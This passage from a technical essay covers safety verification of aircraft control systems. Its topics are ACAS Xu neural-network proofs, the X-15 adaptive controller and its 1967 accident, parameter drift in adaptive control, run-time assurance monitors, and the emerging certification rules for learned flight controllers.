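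One of the properties was that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. This is an open-loop property, like those Airbus proved with Astrée. A network could satisfy it and still command the turn too late, or cancel it a second later.

Solvers have since become much faster. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the same networks and ten properties, for a total of 186 cases, but limits each case to 116 seconds.

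### Closing the loop around the networks

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced simplified open-source versions of ACAS X for closed-loop studies, because parts of the real system were not public. Researchers used 227 hours of processor time to prove that one of these, HorizontalCAS, was safe for a single pair of aircraft speeds.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a proof for the original 45 networks at all the speeds they were meant to handle. Their problem fits the safety claim in the first section:

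| Part of the claim | What Bak and Tran assumed |
|---|---|
| Initial states X₀ | The aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart |
| Plants P | The ownship flies at a constant 100 to 1,200 feet per second and turns exactly as told; the intruder flies straight at up to 1,200 feet per second; the sensors are perfect |
| Safe states S | The aircraft are at least 500 feet apart horizontally whenever they lack vertical separation |
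| Horizon T | The whole encounter, with no fixed number of seconds |

These assumptions make the networks' task easier, since real intruders turn and real sensors are noisy. Bak and Tran reasoned that the system should at least be safe under ideal conditions.

They worked backwards from collisions, as the designers of the original table had done. They divided the collision states into 1,267,200 groups and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second before each. They kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the command that led to the collision, then repeated the process. The system can fail if a path reaches back to the initial states. If every path ends before reaching them, the system is safe, and the proof holds for any length of time.

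Bak and Tran made the search finite by rounding the state before passing it to a network. A proof therefore applies only to a system that includes this rounding. They checked that the collisions they found were real by replaying them on the original networks.

The first collisions appeared within a minute. In one, a fast intruder comes into range and the network immediately commands a turn, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turns it back into danger. A system like this can reduce total collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened, and a comparison of average risk does not reveal those new collisions.

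A third collision came after 159 seconds, so a two-minute simulation of that encounter would have missed it. A few seconds before the collision, the direction to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees and the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The two angles are the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

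They did prove the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), which is faster than most unmanned aircraft fly. They found that the original networks allowed a collision at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation was much less effective at finding failures than the backward search. When the two aircraft stayed at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000. When their relative height was changing, the rate was about one in 21 million. Even 150 million runs of each kind produced no collisions at speeds as extreme as those the backward search found.

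These failures occurred in networks that compressed an early prototype, so they do not mean that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. In 2025 Katz and colleagues still described neural compression as a subject of recent research, and the ACAS X logic they explained used tables. Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the original table, so it is unclear how many of the failures came from the compression. The slow ownship might have needed a warning from further away than the system's range allowed, which would be a limit of the design. The jump at 180 degrees is more likely a fault of the networks.

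### What changed when the table became a network

Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to keep the small size of a network without losing the table's predictability. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies a hybrid of the network and the table. The method divides the inputs into boxes along the table's grid lines, and a solver checks whether the advisories the network can give in each box are consistent with the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) replaces the network with a binary decision diagram, which stores the table as a series of yes-or-no questions and merges repeated parts. This makes it possible to check exact properties of the full decision logic, such as that the system gives no turn instruction when a slower intruder is behind the ownship.

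Both methods are verification in the DO-178C sense. They can show that a compressed controller matches its table or has a stated property, but a controller that matches the table perfectly also reproduces any errors the table contains because of mistakes in the encounter model.

The table and the network need different kinds of checking. An engineer can inspect any entry in the table and change it without affecting distant ones, but a full check has to cover hundreds of billions of states. The network is small enough for a solver to check a continuous range of inputs, including the points between the table's entries. But training determines the network's advice at those points, and retraining it to correct one mistake can change its advice elsewhere.

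The networks kept the table's assumptions about the plant and the time horizon. A reviewer cannot look up the pilot's delay in either the table or the networks, because the designers put it into the probabilities P, the optimisation turned it into costs, and the networks learned to reproduce those costs. If pilots respond more slowly than assumed, the designers must correct the model and recalculate the table. If they use networks, they must also retrain them and repeat every proof, because the old proofs apply only to the old networks.

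## Adaptive flight controllers: the X-15, the NASA F-15 and run-time monitors

The ACAS Xu neural networks stay fixed during a flight, so engineers can analyse them before take-off. An adaptive controller instead changes its gains, the factors by which it multiplies errors to get commands, during the flight. This lets it control an aircraft whose behaviour the designers could not predict exactly.

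The clearance process for fixed control laws is hard to apply to adaptive gains, because engineers calculate stability margins for a known gain at each point in the flight envelope. An adaptive gain depends on the flight so far, so two identical aircraft at the same speed and altitude may have different gains. In the notation of the safety claim, the gains become part of the state x, and an analysis has to cover every value they could reach. Commands have no effect on the stability of a fixed linear loop, but Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) point out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that the stability of an adaptive loop depends on its commands and disturbances.

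### How the X-15 adjusted its gains

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces adaptive control to autopilots of the 1950s, when aircraft began to fly through conditions too varied for one set of controller gains. The X-15, a rocket aircraft dropped from a B-52 at 45,000 feet, was an extreme case. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to work and it had to use small thrusters to turn. A typical flight lasted about 12 minutes.

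One of the three X-15s carried an adaptive control system, the Honeywell MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the rate the pilot had commanded and multiplied the difference by a gain. The system raised this gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the loop was close to instability, then lowered the gain enough to keep the oscillation small. The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data, because the oscillation showed how high the gain could safely go.

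The method assumed that an oscillation would appear whenever the gain was too high, and only then. But slack in the mechanical linkage could hide small movements, letting the gain drift above the critical value until a larger disturbance took up the slack and the controls shook. Engineers had tested the concept on an F-101 fighter, whose linkage had much less slack, and discovered this problem only when they connected the real X-15 hardware to a flight simulator. Pilot inputs, turbulence and electrical noise could also look like an oscillation, and the system then lowered the gain when the aircraft needed more.

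A more dangerous problem arose when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no movement available for roll. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. NASA found that large, slow signals had saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation that should have lowered the gain. The gain rose instead, and the loop became unstable.

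Pilots still preferred the adaptive aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere because it damped oscillations earlier during re-entry. Over 65 flights, only two persistent failures affected its performance.

### The loss of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, the X-15 with an adaptive flight controller broke apart and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline of the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

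| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | An experiment's motor starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 2 min 21 s | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2 min 58 s | He takes direct control of the thrusters |
| 3 min 46 s | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
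| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft starts to break up |

A limit cycle is an oscillation that sustains itself at a constant size. Here it drove the control surfaces back and forth at full speed. It began 44 seconds after the electrical disturbance ended, so noise was not its immediate cause. Barshi and colleagues list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. The aircraft was falling into denser air, where the surfaces became more effective and a gain suited to thin air was far too high.

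The two NASA accounts differ slightly on what destroyed the aircraft. The 1971 report attributes its destruction to motions left over from the spin, which persisted because the saturated system could neither damp nor control them. Barshi and colleagues attribute it to structural loads from the limit cycle. In either case, Adams had escaped the spin, and the controller then prevented him from completing the recovery.

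The adaptive system was only part of the cause. Nobody had tested the experiment's motor in flight-like conditions, because managers did not consider it critical to the flight. Adams also appears to have misread his attitude display, which had two modes. Controllers on the ground saw erratic data for several minutes but kept telling him he was in good shape. Barshi and colleagues think he would very likely have survived if the ground controllers had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared.

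They also think the limit cycle would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. That would have been a difficult decision in the middle of a failure, because a successful re-entry without any artificial damping was unlikely.

### Replaying the accident with a modern controller

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They had no flight recordings from the accident, so they worked from a published account based on radio transcripts. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, 80 seconds into the simulation. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, then left its planned path near the top of the climb and entered a spinning dive with a limit cycle.

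The simulation did not reproduce two events from the real flight: the aircraft's recovery from its spin and the excessive rocking during a planned manoeuvre. The 80 per cent loss was also an assumption, so the simulation shows one set of conditions that could have produced a similar crash. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) later used reconstructed flight data to trace the accident to interacting failures of the electrical power, flight control and instruments.

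Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller. It starts from fixed gains designed for ten points along the trajectory and adds adaptive corrections of limited size. It also calculates how much of the error comes from a saturated actuator and does not adapt to that part. With the same 80 per cent loss, the simulated aircraft completed its mission. The team published a fuller analysis as *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010).

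The simulation is good evidence that the new controller tolerates a weakened control surface, but the failure on the real flight was different. Their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller is therefore too strong. Their original paper describes an actuator model that limits deflection but not speed, although NASA had identified the speed limit as a cause of instability. The simulation also left out the sensors' dynamics and the false instrument readings that misled the pilot.

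### A stability proof that omits fast dynamics

After the X-15, researchers looked for adaptive laws with a mathematical proof of stability, and by around 1980 they had several. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the basic structure of the plant and lacked only the values of its parameters. Rohrs and colleagues tested these laws on a plant with some additional fast dynamics. The designer's model was 2/(s + 1), a simple system that responds to a command over about a second. The real plant was

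2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor represents something like an actuator's lag. Its effect dies away about 15 times faster than the main response, so leaving it out of the model seems reasonable.

Their case with a constant disturbance is simple enough to work through. The desired output is zero, a constant disturbance d adds to the measured output y, and the controller applies −K times y. The adaptive law increases K in proportion to the output multiplied by the error. Since the desired output is zero, the error equals y, and

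dK/dt = y².

A square is never negative, so K can only rise. If K changes slowly, the output settles near y = d/(1 + 2K), which gives

(1 + 2K)³ = (1 + 2K₀)³ + 6d²t,

where K₀ is the starting gain. In the designer's model this does no harm, because the loop is stable for every positive K and a higher gain suppresses the disturbance better. With the fast dynamics included, the loop is stable only while

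31 × 259 > 229 + 458K,

or K below about 17. K therefore drifts slowly towards a limit that does not exist in the model. Starting from Rohrs and colleagues' value of 0.65, it reaches the limit after these times:

| Constant disturbance d | Time until the loop becomes unstable |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13 minutes |
| 1 | 2 hours |
| 0.3 | 22 hours |
| 0.1 | 8 days |

In their own simulation with a disturbance of 3, the output appeared to settle for a long time, but the loop became unstable within 20 minutes. They found that the delay before instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance remaining at the output, as in the table, so a smaller disturbance postpones the failure but does not prevent it.

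The model gap and the time horizon are inseparable here, because the omitted dynamics determine which gain is dangerous and the disturbance determines how long the controller takes to reach it. A one-hour test with a disturbance of 1 would show a small, shrinking error. Restarting the computer would reset the gain K, just as it reset the Boeing 787's counters. Boeing could calculate when its counter would overflow, but to calculate a safe running time, an adaptive controller's designer would need to know the largest disturbance the aircraft will meet. An error of a factor of 3 in that estimate changes the calculated time by a factor of 9.

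Oscillating signals can cause a faster failure. When Rohrs and colleagues commanded a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant's lag reached 180 degrees, the loop became unstable within 20 seconds. A similar command at 8 radians per second caused no instability during the run, but a disturbance at that frequency made the gain drift until the loop failed, which took less than ten minutes.

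Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe this slow instability as a new phenomenon that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

### Stopping the drift

Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the replies into two groups. The first keeps the adaptive law but requires commands that vary enough for the controller to learn the correct gains, a condition called persistent excitation. The second changes the law. The table shows four common remedies applied to the example above.

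| Remedy | Effect on the gain K | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent excitation | Varied commands keep pulling K towards the right value | That the commands are strong enough to outweigh the disturbance |
| Dead zone | K stops changing while the error is small | How large an error the disturbance can cause |
| Sigma-modification | K leaks slowly back towards zero | How fast a leak is needed to outweigh the drift |
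| Projection | K cannot rise above a ceiling | Which gains are safe with the omitted dynamics |

Persistent excitation has an obvious drawback in an aircraft, because the aircraft must be continually disturbed. It can also cause the instability it is meant to prevent, since the fast sine wave that made the example unstable also counts as excitation. Rohrs and colleagues therefore wanted strong excitation at low frequencies, but warned that this would not solve every problem.

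Sigma-modification adds a term −σK to the adaptive law:

dK/dt = y² − σK.

With σ = 0.01 and a disturbance of 3, K settles at about 5.8, below the limit of 17, but a disturbance above about 14 would push it past that limit. The leak also pulls K away from a good value when there is no disturbance. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) criticises the method for poor transient behaviour and for leaving an error whose size depends on the unknown parameter, so the designer cannot calculate it in advance. It recommends alternatives that include a dead zone.

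Projection is easier to check. A ceiling of 10 on K would stop the drift well before 17, however long the controller ran. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that projection keeps the signals bounded for any command and for a class of omitted dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. The guarantee has no time limit, but it still needs a set P, because the designer must know enough about the omitted dynamics to choose a ceiling of 10 instead of 20.

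*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the guarantees are no longer global when the plant is complicated by unmodelled dynamics and input limits. The safety claim then covers a smaller set of initial states X₀. Parameter drift is also still a research topic. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) concerns a way to prevent it by ending adaptation.

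### Neural networks on NASA's F-15

In the mid-2000s, NASA flew an adaptive neural network on an F-15 fighter modified with canards. The network was meant to help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. A conventional part of the controller used an approximate model of the aircraft to calculate the control-surface movements needed for the desired motion. The network adjusted its weights during flight based on the difference between the desired and actual motion, and added corrections to the commands.

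NASA's engineers restricted the tests to a small part of the flight envelope. They simulated the damage in software, for example by holding one half of the horizontal tail still, so that the pilot could end the failure by switching off the experiment. Because of these precautions, NASA did not have to prove that the network would always learn the right corrections.

They also placed a "floating limiter" on the network's output. It kept the correction within a window that could move only slowly, so the network could build up a large correction over time, but a sudden jump would hit the edge of the window. If the output stayed at the edge too long, the aircraft returned to its conventional controller. The limiter is useful when nobody knows the network's correct output in advance, because it checks how fast the output changes instead of its exact value. It would not by itself catch a slow drift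 like the one in Rohrs's example.

In formation flying with the simulated tail failure, adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll. A correction that reduces tracking error can still make an aircraft harder to fly, because the pilot is also adapting to it.

NASA later flew a deliberately simple adaptive controller on a modified F/A-18 to see whether traditional flight qualification methods could test it adequately. NASA also included an adaptive component in the control system of its Moon rocket, the Space Launch System. According to VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, this component adjusts a conventional controller whose gains follow a planned schedule, and NASA assessed the stability of the combination.

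### Run-time assurance and the switching condition

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should consider existing adaptive laws only where they could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable. The Simplex architecture is a general form of this idea. An unverified, high-performance controller operates until the system approaches the boundary of its safe envelope, and a decision module then switches to a simpler, verified controller (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, *GURU*, 2026). Aerospace engineers call this approach run-time assurance.

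Switching at the safety limit itself would be too late. The monitor needs a smaller set R of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe for every plant in P. It may leave the unverified controller in charge only if

every state that could occur before the next check lies in R.

This resembles the "safeable" advisories in ACAS X, which are acceptable only while a later advisory can still prevent a collision.

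Take the worked example with the limited actuator from the discussion of the Gripen. The actuator can change the error by at most 0.01 per 10-millisecond tick, so the backup can recover only from errors below 0.5. In the worst case, the unverified controller pushes the error the wrong way at full strength:

e(k+1) = 1.0200 e(k) + 0.01.

The monitor has to switch early enough that the error is still no more than 0.5 at the next check.

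| Time between checks | Largest error at which the monitor can wait |
|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.480 |
| 100 ms | 0.320 |
| 300 ms | 0.052 |
| 350 ms | About 0 |

With checks every 350 milliseconds, the unverified controller could never safely take control. The safety claim therefore also depends on a much shorter time horizon, the look-ahead time. If the condition holds at every check and the backup works, the system stays safe for any length of time.

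The monitor still depends on a plant model. If the real factor is 1.0202, the tiny discrepancy from the first section, the backup can recover only from errors below 0.495. If the monitor has not switched to the backup when the error is 0.4804, the error could be 0.5001 one tick later, which is too large for recovery. Engineers need to calculate the threshold for the worst plant in P and add a margin. This requires them to understand the aircraft, the backup and the sensors that measure the aircraft's position, though no longer the unverified controller.

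The ASTM F3269 standard turns this approach into a recommended practice for aircraft. The first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems generally. The standard separates the complex function, which developers may be unable to verify by conventional means, from the safety monitor, the switch and the recovery function, so less software needs the strictest development process. Developers must still show that the monitor will detect the danger in time and that the recovery function will work from the state in which it takes over.

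### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path would only just clear the ground, the system takes control and performs the recovery. In 2016, it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

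Here the unverified controller is the pilot. The system does not need to know whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted, but it needs a good model of the recovery. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second and takes one second to begin its pull-up. It loses 125 metres in that second. At n g, the path curves with a radius of roughly V²/((n − 1)g), so the further height loss is

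V²(1 − cos 30°)/((n − 1)g).

| Pull-up | Total height lost | Time to level flight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 g | 338 m | 4.3 s |
| 4 g | 410 m | 5.4 s |

If the system assumes 5 g but the aircraft can manage only 4 g, the recovery needs 72 metres more than predicted. A four-second look-ahead would also be too short, because the aircraft would still be descending when the prediction ends.

The designers made the system act at almost the last moment because a large safety margin would cause it to take over during deliberate low flying. A pilot who often had to fight it would have reason to switch it off. Acting so late makes an accurate model of the aircraft and the terrain more important.

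### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and to fly experimental control software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force used it to test controllers trained by machine learning, including in simulated dogfights against a piloted F-16. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the learned controller, but they did not need to during the dogfights. The aircraft could also disengage experimental software automatically when it exceeded preset limits and return control to the safety pilot.

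This arrangement relies on a human as part of the backup, so it assumes that the pilot will respond correctly and in time, which is the assumption that failed on the 737 MAX. It is a much better assumption here because the safety pilots were trained test pilots who expected the software to misbehave, and their main task was to watch it.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. A good flight with one version is weak evidence about the next version, especially after retraining. But evidence about the monitor and the backup can accumulate across flights if the team leaves them unchanged and keeps the aircraft within the conditions they were designed for.

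## Learned controllers under today's certification rules

Learned controllers have flown the X-62A, an experimental aircraft, with safety pilots on board. A controller in an airliner needs certification, and as of December 2026 neither Europe nor the United States has an established way to certify a learned controller whose failure could be catastrophic. This includes any learned controller that would implement the main control laws of a fly-by-wire airliner.

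### What the authorities will accept

Engineers train controllers in two main ways. In supervised learning, a network learns to reproduce the known answers to a set of examples, as the ACAS Xu networks reproduced the scores in a table. In reinforcement learning, a network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a higher score. Reinforcement learning suits flight control because nobody has to know the right answer in advance.

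The authorities have started with supervised learning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, compare the two authorities' approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025). They report that at first EASA will accept only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and will accept no learned components at software levels A or B. A designer cannot claim a lower level for a network by arguing that it is a small part of a larger system.

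The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after installation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The first approvals will go to learned AI, beginning with less critical uses. The adaptive network on NASA's F-15 would count as learning AI.

The FAA works through individual projects. In one, Collins Aerospace replaced an algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes with a small neural network that needs much less computation. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance for this level D function. The agreement is a useful precedent for documenting a network but a weak one for flight control, because a bad altitude recommendation has no effect unless the pilot follows it.

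SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. The first issue will cover only fixed networks trained by supervised learning, up to level C, according to their slide presentation on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first SAE ballot brought about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

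EASA is also turning its guidance into regulation, and published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary by the drone website 120magl, lists online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the proposal's exclusions. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

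| Document | Status in December 2026 | Most critical use covered | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Final guidance | Level C | No |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Excludes potentially catastrophic failures | No |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy, with case-by-case approvals | Starts at about level D | Not at first |
| ARP6983/ED-324, issue 1 | Draft | Level C | No |

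In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The consultation closed in August. Industry's plans are more modest for now. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists examples that include using cameras to spot other aircraft, runways and debris, but no flight control law.

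### Operating domain, data and simulators

All these documents require developers to state an operating domain, the conditions in which the learned component is supposed to work. The domain describes much of the set P and the initial states X₀ in the safety claim. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants where the domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions. It also suggests asking whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations, which Boeing's simulator tests for MCAS did not settle.

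The training data must then cover the domain, which is difficult with many inputs. Suppose a controller has ten inputs and engineers divide the range of each into ten intervals. This gives 10¹⁰ combinations, and a million examples can cover at most 0.01 per cent of them. Many combinations are physically impossible, but deciding which ones requires a model of the aircraft.

EASA also wants developers to quantify how well a network will perform on new data. The simplest way to set a limit on its error rate is by testing. By the same calculation as for software failure rates, if a network made no errors on 300,000 independent examples, developers could say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate was below 10⁻⁵ per decision. A controller that acts every 10 milliseconds makes 360,000 decisions an hour, so this limit would allow up to 3.6 wrong decisions an hour on average.

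Closed-loop control adds another difficulty, because a wrong command can take the aircraft into states that the examples did not include. Suppose each of T steps carries a chance ε of such a mistake, and every later step then goes wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps is about

εT²/2.

For ε = 10⁻⁵ and one minute of control (6,000 steps), this gives 180 wrong steps. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be 0.06. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that errors in a controller trained to imitate an expert can grow in this way, with the square of the horizon. Engineers therefore learn little about a controller from its error rate on a fixed test set unless they also test it in the loop.

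Simulators need more scrutiny in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. EASA asks a company to qualify its training tools only if the company claims certification credit for them, and otherwise concentrates on the finished network. This is reasonable for supervised learning, because a test on independent data should reveal a mistake in the training tools. In reinforcement learning, the same simulator is often used for both training and testing, so the test won't reveal a mistake in the simulator. In the first section's worked example, a controller trained in a simulator with the factor 1.0200 would be designed for the wrong plant but would still pass a test in that simulator.

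For a learned controller, the time horizon is how long its data remain representative. EASA suggests asking how an operator will detect data drift, a gradual change in the inputs. A network that recognises runways may get worse as airports change their lights and markings, even if its software stays the same.

For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the quality and completeness of datasets, testing, and monitoring after release. The manufacturer has to combine these into an argument that the component is safe in the vehicle. As a publicly available specification, it is provisional, and like ISO 26262 it is voluntary in the United States.

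### Declared uncertainty ranges

Clearing a fighter's control laws starts with declaring a range for every uncertain quantity. Engineers can do the same for a learned controller, and many already train controllers on simulated vehicles with parameters drawn at random from such ranges.

In *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, Gaudet (2026) trained an autopilot for a missile interceptor in this way. The ranges included altitudes of 15 to 25 kilometres and target speeds of 3,000 to 4,000 metres per second, and the simulator also varied the aerodynamics. In ideal conditions, the learned autopilot performed about as well as a conventional one. With uncertain aerodynamics or an evading target, it hit the target more often than the conventional one and used less control effort. It also handled target manoeuvres absent from its training.

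All of these results come from simulation. Gaudet also gave every autopilot the target's true relative velocity, which a real interceptor would have to estimate. The engagements last only seconds, so a slow drift would have little time to affect the outcome.

Random training covers the extremes of P poorly. With five uncertain parameters, the chance that a random draw puts all five in the worst tenth of their ranges is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Crashing only in that region barely lowers a controller's average score, so training does little to correct it.

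Optimisation-based clearance addresses this weakness. The algorithm that found the worst pilot inputs for the ADMIRE fighter needed only a simulation, so it would work equally well with a neural network in the loop. Engineers can train the network on the failures it finds, but must then repeat the search on the retrained network.

### Stability margins and invariants

Networks built like those for ACAS Xu are piecewise linear, so within a small region they behave like a fixed set of gains. Engineers can calculate gain and phase margins there as for any other controller. They can also measure margins without looking inside the network, using flight tests like those on the X-29.

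A margin at one point says less about the behaviour elsewhere than it does for a conventional control law. Suppose that a learned controller in the worked example corrects 0.0300 times the error up to an error of 0.2. Training contained few larger errors, and beyond 0.2 the correction rises by only 0.0100 for each additional unit of error. Near zero, the loop tolerates plant factors up to 1.0300, a comfortable margin. Above 0.2, the loop is

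e(k+1) = 1.0200 e(k) − 0.0100 e(k) − 0.0040 = 1.0100 e(k) − 0.0040.

An error of exactly 0.4 stays constant, and any larger error grows. An error that starts at 0.45 passes the limit of 1.0 in 2.5 seconds. A conventional controller with a saturated actuator can fail in the same way, but its designers know where saturation begins, whereas the learned controller's behavior changes wherever its training data ran out.

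An invariant gives the range of starting errors for which this loop is safe. If the error starts at 0.4 or less in magnitude, it never exceeds 0.4, so the loop stays safe for all time. If the plant factor is really 1.0202, the range shrinks to about 0.392, and the proof has to use the smaller figure.

The same reasoning applies to a network with many inputs, but someone has to find the invariant set. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes invariance as the traditional meaning of safety in control. It also says that neural controllers and vision systems are difficult to verify formally, and that formal verification has serious scalability problems.

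One approach is to train a second network whose output marks the boundary of the safe set. A solver then searches for a state where the safety condition fails, and training continues with that counterexample until the solver finds no more. Trusting the result requires trusting the solver, but neither network. The search becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows.

### Proofs for a limited time

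If nobody can find an invariant, engineers can calculate every state the loop could reach within a fixed period. The difficulty is keeping the calculated set close to the true one. An analysis that handles each operation separately, a problem that Astrée avoids by simplifying expressions, loses the dependence between the plant's effect and the correction. For the original controller from the worked example, which is safe forever when the factor is 1.0200, it would add the two and conclude that the error could grow by

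1.0200 + 0.0201 = 1.0401

at each tick. Starting from 0.1, the calculated error would pass 1.0 after 59 ticks, or 0.59 seconds. Better tools keep track of the dependence, but a nonlinear plant and a large network still make the calculated set spread with every step.

A standard benchmark from the ARCH-COMP verification competition shows what is practical to verify. A neural network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each controls the speed of a car following another. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, with the following car travelling at about 30 metres per second and the lead car at about 32, and the lead car brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Verification tools can prove in seconds to minutes that the gap stays safe for five seconds.

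The proof ends at five seconds, when the lead car is still travelling at about 23 metres per second and needs another 11 seconds to stop. A proof over a longer period, or a safe set that contains every state reached at five seconds, would cover the remaining time.

The second of these ideas works for a controller that guides a spacecraft toward a target in orbit, described in *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (Silva and Silvestre, 2026). The controller chooses thruster pulses by planning up to 51 steps ahead. Silva and Silvestre solve this planning problem in advance, rather than on board, and store the answers as a table of linear rules. The table occupies 10.5 megabytes, and looking up a command takes less than 300 nanoseconds.

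The proof tracks every state the spacecraft could reach from its permitted starting positions until the whole set lies inside an invariant region where the controller acts as a single fixed gain. A finite calculation therefore gives a guarantee with no time limit. Although this controller is not learned, the method could in principle apply to a piecewise linear network, which is the same kind of function as the table.

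Silva and Silvestre also state part of the model gap in metres. Over one sampling period, their linear equations for orbital motion are wrong by 0.31 metres when the spacecraft are 2 kilometres apart and by 115 metres when they are 100 kilometres apart. They treat this error as a disturbance with a known limit and restrict the method to close range and to targets in nearly circular orbits. A mission designer can check a planned trajectory against these conditions, which the Ariane 5 designers could not do with the hidden limit on BH.

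### Recorded assumptions and independent review

EASA expects developers to document every step from raw data to the installed network. If the hardware that runs the network changes, they must work out which parts of the approval to repeat. For reinforcement learning, a useful record would include the simulator version, parameter ranges, actuator delays and reward function.

This record captures only deliberate choices. If every flight in the training data had a healthy airspeed sensor, the network may depend on one, and no engineer will have written that down. Formal assumptions therefore need to be backed by tests that break them, for example by removing one sensor at a time. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them.

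Reviewers cannot use some of their usual methods on a neural network. They cannot trace individual weights to requirements, and structural coverage is useless because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, one test can exercise every neuron. But independent reviewers can still inspect the data and the simulator, run the network on examples the developers have never seen, and repeat any proof with a different solver.

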